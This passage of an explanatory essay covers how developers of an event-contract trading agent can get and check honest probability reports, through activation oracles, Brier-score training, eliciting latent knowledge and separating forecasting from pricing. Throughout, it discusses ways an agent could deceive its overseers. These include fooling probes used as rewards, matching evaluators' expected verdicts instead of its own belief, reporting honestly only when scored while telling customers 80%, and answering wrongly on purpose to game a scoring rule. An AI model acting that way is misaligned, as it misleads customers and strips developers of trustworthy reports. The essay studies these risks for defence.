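Newer methods try to describe the contents of activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so a developer could ask one what probability the New York agent assigns to a hot day. Unlike a probe, it wouldn't need new training for each question.

An activation oracle's answer would still be a number written by a language model, and it would have many of the same problems as the agent's own answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts. The agent may be using a probability even if the oracle doesn't mention one.

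An oracle's confidence in its answer is also separate from the agent's confidence in the event. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines how far to trust an oracle's answers. It cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction in a model's activations corresponding to its written confidence is almost unrelated to the direction that predicts whether it is right. An oracle that answered "70%" might therefore be describing the confidence the agent was about to state, not how likely the agent was to be correct. There seems to be little evidence yet on whether oracles can report probabilities accurately, so a developer should check their answers the same way as a probe's readings.

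Training an agent to produce particular readings on a probe or an oracle can make those readings unreliable, because the agent may learn to change them without changing the estimate it acts on.

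## Training honest reports and building the forecast in as a separate step

The New York agent's developer could try to prevent misleading forecasts instead of detecting them afterwards. Before the agent starts trading, the developer could train it to report its estimates honestly. Alternatively, the developer could build the agent in two parts, one that makes forecasts and one that turns them into prices.

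### Training on events that become public

Honest reporting is easiest to train when the right answer soon becomes public. For example, the agent reports a probability for a contract on tomorrow's high temperature, and once the official temperature comes out, the training program rewards the agent under a proper scoring rule. Over thousands of contracts, this pushes the agent towards reporting its best estimate, as long as no other reward depends on the report.

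*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies this idea to language models that answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only right answers, so it doesn't penalise guessing and often makes a model's confidence less accurate. The alternative adds a Brier score to the reward. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its stated confidence q and that result. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

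p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by stating q = p. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the experiments, this training improved calibration, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

The proof covers only scoring rules with bounded penalties. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, and it is scored with the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no limit. Giving that answer with 30% confidence scores 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with zero confidence, scores 0, so the model has a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. An agent that only reports the probability of a fixed event can't choose which answer to give, so either kind of rule works.

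The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that, after training on proper scores, matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. It also warns that rewarding a forecast against a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise the outcome in its reasoning. Market prices provide training targets sooner than outcomes do, but they contain errors from herding and thin trading. An agent trained to match them may also learn to report the market's estimate instead of its own.

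### Facts the developer never learns

Some questions about trading never get a public answer. Suppose ten customers bought hot-day contracts this morning, and the developer wants to know whether they are one person using ten accounts. Compliance staff can judge from the records, but they may never find out if they were wrong. The agent may have a better estimate than theirs, but a training reward can't depend directly on a fact the developer never observes.

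In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem of training a model to report what it knows in such cases. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans keep the diamond safe, and others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that predicts the camera's picture correctly must somehow take the tampering into account, but people who see only the picture can't tell that anything is wrong.

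An obvious approach is to add a second part to the model, called a reporter, and train it on easy cases in which people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce: a direct translator, which converts the model's understanding of events into an answer, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both answer every easy case correctly, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

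Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this worry into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how variables affect one another, what an agent observes before it acts, and what its reward depends on. An answer is honest if it is the value the agent considers most likely, given its own model of the world and what it has observed. An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes.

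In their setting, an evaluator makes its own best guess, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always gives the answer it expects from the evaluator is an evaluation simulator. The table shows how the two kinds of agent might answer the question about the ten accounts.

| Evidence | Staff's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: all the accounts share an address | One person | One person | One person |
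| Training: the accounts belong to ten well-known firms | Ten customers | Ten customers | Ten customers |
| After training: the only link is a pattern in the order sizes that staff overlook | Ten customers | One person | Ten customers |

Both agents earn full reward in training, and more cases of the first two kinds wouldn't separate them.

### What the theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes during training. Every agent that earns the highest possible reward is then an evaluation simulator. For example, if staff always clear accounts registered in different states, the agent earns more by clearing them too, even when it believes one person controls them all.

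Random mistakes do less harm. Suppose staff reach the wrong verdict in a random 10% of cases, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that one person controls the accounts. It should expect a 66% chance that staff will reach that verdict, so its best guess is still that one person controls them. If the developer scored probabilities instead of best guesses, the agent would do best by reporting 66%. A developer who knew the error rate could convert this back to 70%.

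The impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation that training doesn't cover. If the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that do as well as possible on the training cases over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, giving the most likely answer and matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers on the training cases, so an agent that always tries to match the evaluator gets a perfect score. By assumption, nothing else about the training favours the honest agent.

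The theorem therefore shows that training cannot guarantee honesty if it judges agents only by their behaviour and has no preference among those that behave equally well. The paper's abstract suggests that no training based only on behaviour could guarantee honesty, but the formal result also assumes this indifference. Real training may not be indifferent, since gradient descent might find honest agents more easily than simulators, or the reverse. The theorem does not establish how likely either is, so it is compatible with a method that produces honest agents 99% of the time.

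The theorem also does not cover training that uses access to a model's internals, such as rewards based on its activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work, although an agent could learn to fool a probe whose output is used as a reward.

It also doesn't apply if the evaluator is right in every situation, as when a contract pays according to the official temperature, which is then the right answer by definition. A more general result by Friedl and colleagues still matters here, because training can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training case. One goal might be to always report the best estimate. Another might be to report it when the developer will score the answer, and otherwise to report whatever sells contracts. If the developer scores every training forecast, an agent with the second goal could report its best estimate of 70%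 in training and then tell customers 80%. Scoring some realistic conversations with customers would help, but only for conversations similar enough to those in training.

The formal definition of honesty concerns best guesses, so an agent that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure would give the same honest answer. The argument extends to probabilities. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that one person controls the accounts but thinks there is only a 20% chance that staff will notice. If the developer scores the agent's reports against the staff's verdicts, the agent does best by reporting 20%.

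*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to make honest answers more likely. The developer trains the model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each evaluator is, and then asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. In the trading example, the evaluators might range from a new employee to a team with access to bank records. The model might extend the pattern to an evaluator who has all the information the model has, but this isn't guaranteed because no such evaluator appears in training.

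### A negotiator with explicit probabilities

A developer who can't be sure an agent's reports are honest can make the agent's actions depend on a recorded forecast. Raven-Agent, by Wang and colleagues, works this way, and its developer can replace the forecasting model without changing the trading code.

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, built a similar agent for bargaining. The agent works on a collection of conversations in which two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three items, and a package is worth 5 points if it holds the camper's first choice, 4 for the second and 3 for the third. The other camper therefore has one of six possible rankings.

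At each turn, a language model with 8 billion parameters scores how well the conversation fits each of the six rankings, and the agent converts the scores into probabilities. The agent then chooses, from all possible divisions, the one with the highest total of its own points and the other camper's expected points. Suppose water is the agent's second choice, worth 4 points. If the agent thinks water is the other camper's first, second or third choice with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, a package is worth 4.3 points to them on average, and the agent offers them the water. With chances of 20%, 40% and 40%, the average is 3.8, and the agent keeps the water. An observer who saw only the offer would learn whether the average was above or below 4, while the developer can read all six probabilities from the record.

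The agent gives explicit probabilities without making the reasoning behind them explicit. Cui and Lin tried having the model score only the newest message and using Bayes' rule to combine that score with the earlier ones, but this did worse than giving every ranking the same probability. The agent works because the model rereads the whole conversation each time and weighs the evidence internally.

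Cui and Lin then trained a second 8-billion-parameter model, the student, to imitate the first system, the teacher. The student writes out its six probabilities, then an action and a message. Cui and Lin tested both systems on 1,054 turns from 150 conversations that were in neither system's training data. The Brier score in the table is averaged over the six rankings, and lower is better. The agreement score measures how well each system predicted when people accepted an offer, and a perfect score is 1.

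| System | Brier score | Agreement on accepting offers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.085 | 0.897 |
| Teacher's planning rule with equal probabilities | 0.139 | 0.926 |
| Student | 0.114 | 0.908 |
| Student trained without writing probabilities | none | 0.921 |
| Larger model (70 billion parameters) with a detailed prompt | 0.194 | 0.947 |

The student kept about half of the teacher's improvement over equal probabilities. The larger model's score may be unfairly poor because Cui and Lin estimated its probabilities from only five sampled answers per turn.

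Stating probabilities seems to have hurt the student's performance only slightly, since its agreement score fell from 0.921 to 0.908. But the models were responding to recorded conversations between people, so the test doesn't measure whether they would get worse deals in live bargaining. It also provides no evidence that the teacher's probabilities improved its decisions, because the same planning rule agreed with people more often when every ranking had equal probability.

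The student also hardly used the probabilities it wrote. When Cui and Lin replaced them with complete certainty in the correct ranking, its action changed on 1.5% of turns, compared with 1.8% for complete certainty in a wrong ranking. On 181 turns with a clear decision to make, the student took the action the planning rule recommended for its stated probabilities only 76 times. It had learned to imitate the teacher's probabilities and actions without learning to base the actions on the probabilities. A developer could restore the connection by having the planning code choose the action from the student's probabilities.

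### A fixed rule from confidence to bet

With a simple enough rule, even an outsider can recover the number behind a bet. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, simulated markets in which each language model saw the current prices, chose one of two answers to a question, and stated its confidence c. Ordinary code then placed the bet. If c was above the answer's price p, the code spent

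s = min(c − p, 0.95) × W,

where W was the agent's wealth. Unless the 95% limit applies, which is possible only at prices of $0.05 or less, the inversion is

c = p + s/W.

An agent with $100 that spends $30 at a price of $0.60 must have stated a confidence of 90%. If it doesn't bet, its confidence was at most 60%.

This recovers the agents' stated confidence exactly, but that confidence was a poor indicator of whether their answers were correct. It clustered between 90% and 100% regardless of their accuracy, and the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered only about 70% of the questions correctly on its own.

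The stated confidence may also differ from what the agent believes. Begin and colleagues told some agents to work out the right answer and then use the same rule to bet against it. If one of them spent $30 at $0.60, the formula would again return 90%, even if the agent thought the answer it bet on was probably wrong. The rule prevents the agent from shading its bet away from its stated confidence, but it can't make the stated confidence honest.

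### How training for profit can shade the forecast

The separation between forecast and price may not last if the developer then trains the whole agent for profit. Suppose one part of the New York agent outputs a probability, and a fixed rule sets the ask quote 0.4 above it in log-odds and the bid quote 0.4 below. The developer trains the agent to earn profit while avoiding risk. When the agent holds 44 contracts, it would do better with lower quotes, but the rule ignores inventory, so the agent can lower its quotes only by lowering the forecast. If the forecasting part can see the inventory, it may learn to output 60% when it would otherwise output 70%. The developer would then record 60% as the agent's forecast, when it is only the centre of the agent's quotes.

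Training for profit alone can also leave a forecast almost unconstrained. If the rule is to buy one contract whenever the forecast is above the price, then at a price of $0.70, forecasts of 75% and 95% lead to the same trade and the same profit. The agent therefore has no reason to correct a forecast of 95% to 75%.

In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, Mukherjee and Panda (2026) found both effects in models that forecast Indian electricity prices for a battery owner. The owner buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, so the profit depends mainly on price differences within the day. If the battery lost no energy, adding the same amount to every forecast price wouldn't change its schedule.

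Mukherjee and Panda's battery returns 85% of the energy it takes in. If every forecast price is 573 rupees per megawatt-hour too high, the battery appears to pay an extra 573 rupees for each megawatt-hour it buys and to earn an extra 487 rupees for the 0.85 megawatt-hours it sells. The error discourages trading as much as a fee of 86 rupees per megawatt-hour bought. Forecast errors can make price differences look larger than they are and lead to too much trading, and the inflated forecast guards against this. They calculated that 573 rupees was the best upward shift under a standard training loss that stands in for lost profit.

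The models they trained were off by much more than that. With 150 training steps at each update, forecasts in the first year were on average 2,449 rupees too high. The legal maximum price was 12,000 for most of that year. With 5,000 steps, the error fell to 427. Most of the drift therefore came from stopping training early, not from any benefit of inflated forecasts, and it was in a direction that barely affected the training loss.

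An inflated forecast can work for one use but not another. In one of their examples, power costs 5 now and 10 later, and trading costs 4. A forecast of 7 and 14 is too high, but it leads the battery to trade and earn 1. If the owner knows that prices can't exceed 10 and cuts the second forecast to 10, the forecast becomes more accurate. But the predicted price rise is then only 3, which is less than the cost of trading, so the battery doesn't trade.

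### Keeping profit out of the forecast

The developer can limit this shading by also scoring the forecast against the outcome during training. A heavier penalty for error leaves a smaller shift, as with an outside stake in a report. When Mukherjee and Panda added a squared-error penalty to the training loss, the best upward shift was 235 rupees with a small penalty and 34 rupees with a penalty ten times as large.

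To remove the incentive completely, the developer can train the forecasting part only on a proper scoring rule, freeze it, and then train the pricing part for profit. The two parts can also learn at the same time if the software stops the profit signal from changing the forecasting part. If one language model does both jobs, training it to trade also changes the weights it uses to forecast, so the developer should use two models or a frozen copy for forecasting.

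Mukherjee and Panda tested a partial version of this, which they call anchoring. A separate regression, trained only for accuracy, predicts the day's average price, and training for profit can change only the pattern around that average. The table shows the first-year results. Lost profit is how much less a one-megawatt battery earns than it would if all prices were known in advance, in thousands of rupees per year.

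| Forecast | Training steps per update | Average error in rupees | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for profit, not anchored | 150 | +2,449 | 660 |
| Trained for profit, not anchored | 2,000 | +606 | 462 |
| Trained for profit, anchored | 150 | +344 | 490 |
| Trained for profit, anchored | 2,000 | +344 | 486 |

Anchoring helped a lot when training was short, but with longer training the unanchored model lost slightly less profit. Forecasts that never received a profit signal did better still: the regression alone lost 445, and a simple average of three such forecasts lost 408. Over the following three years, that average also beat all five profit-trained methods, by about 0.7% of the profit available with perfect foresight. In this market, then, blocking the profit signal did not appear to reduce profit. These were small statistical models that predicted electricity prices, and there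 seems to be little direct evidence yet for language models that trade event contracts.

Profit can still influence the forecast through the developer's choices. If the developer tries twenty forecasting models and keeps the one that earns the most, that model may have won because its errors best offset a flaw in the pricing rule. The developer can avoid this by choosing the model with the best forecast score.

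The pricing part may also learn to ignore the forecast. If it receives the weather data or the customers' orders, it can form its own estimate, and the recorded 70% may have as little effect as the probabilities that Cui and Lin's student wrote. The developer can test for this by changing the recorded forecast and checking whether the quotes move with it. A safer design sends all evidence about the event, including customers' latest purchases, to the forecasting part and gives the pricing part only the forecast, the inventory and the terms of trade.
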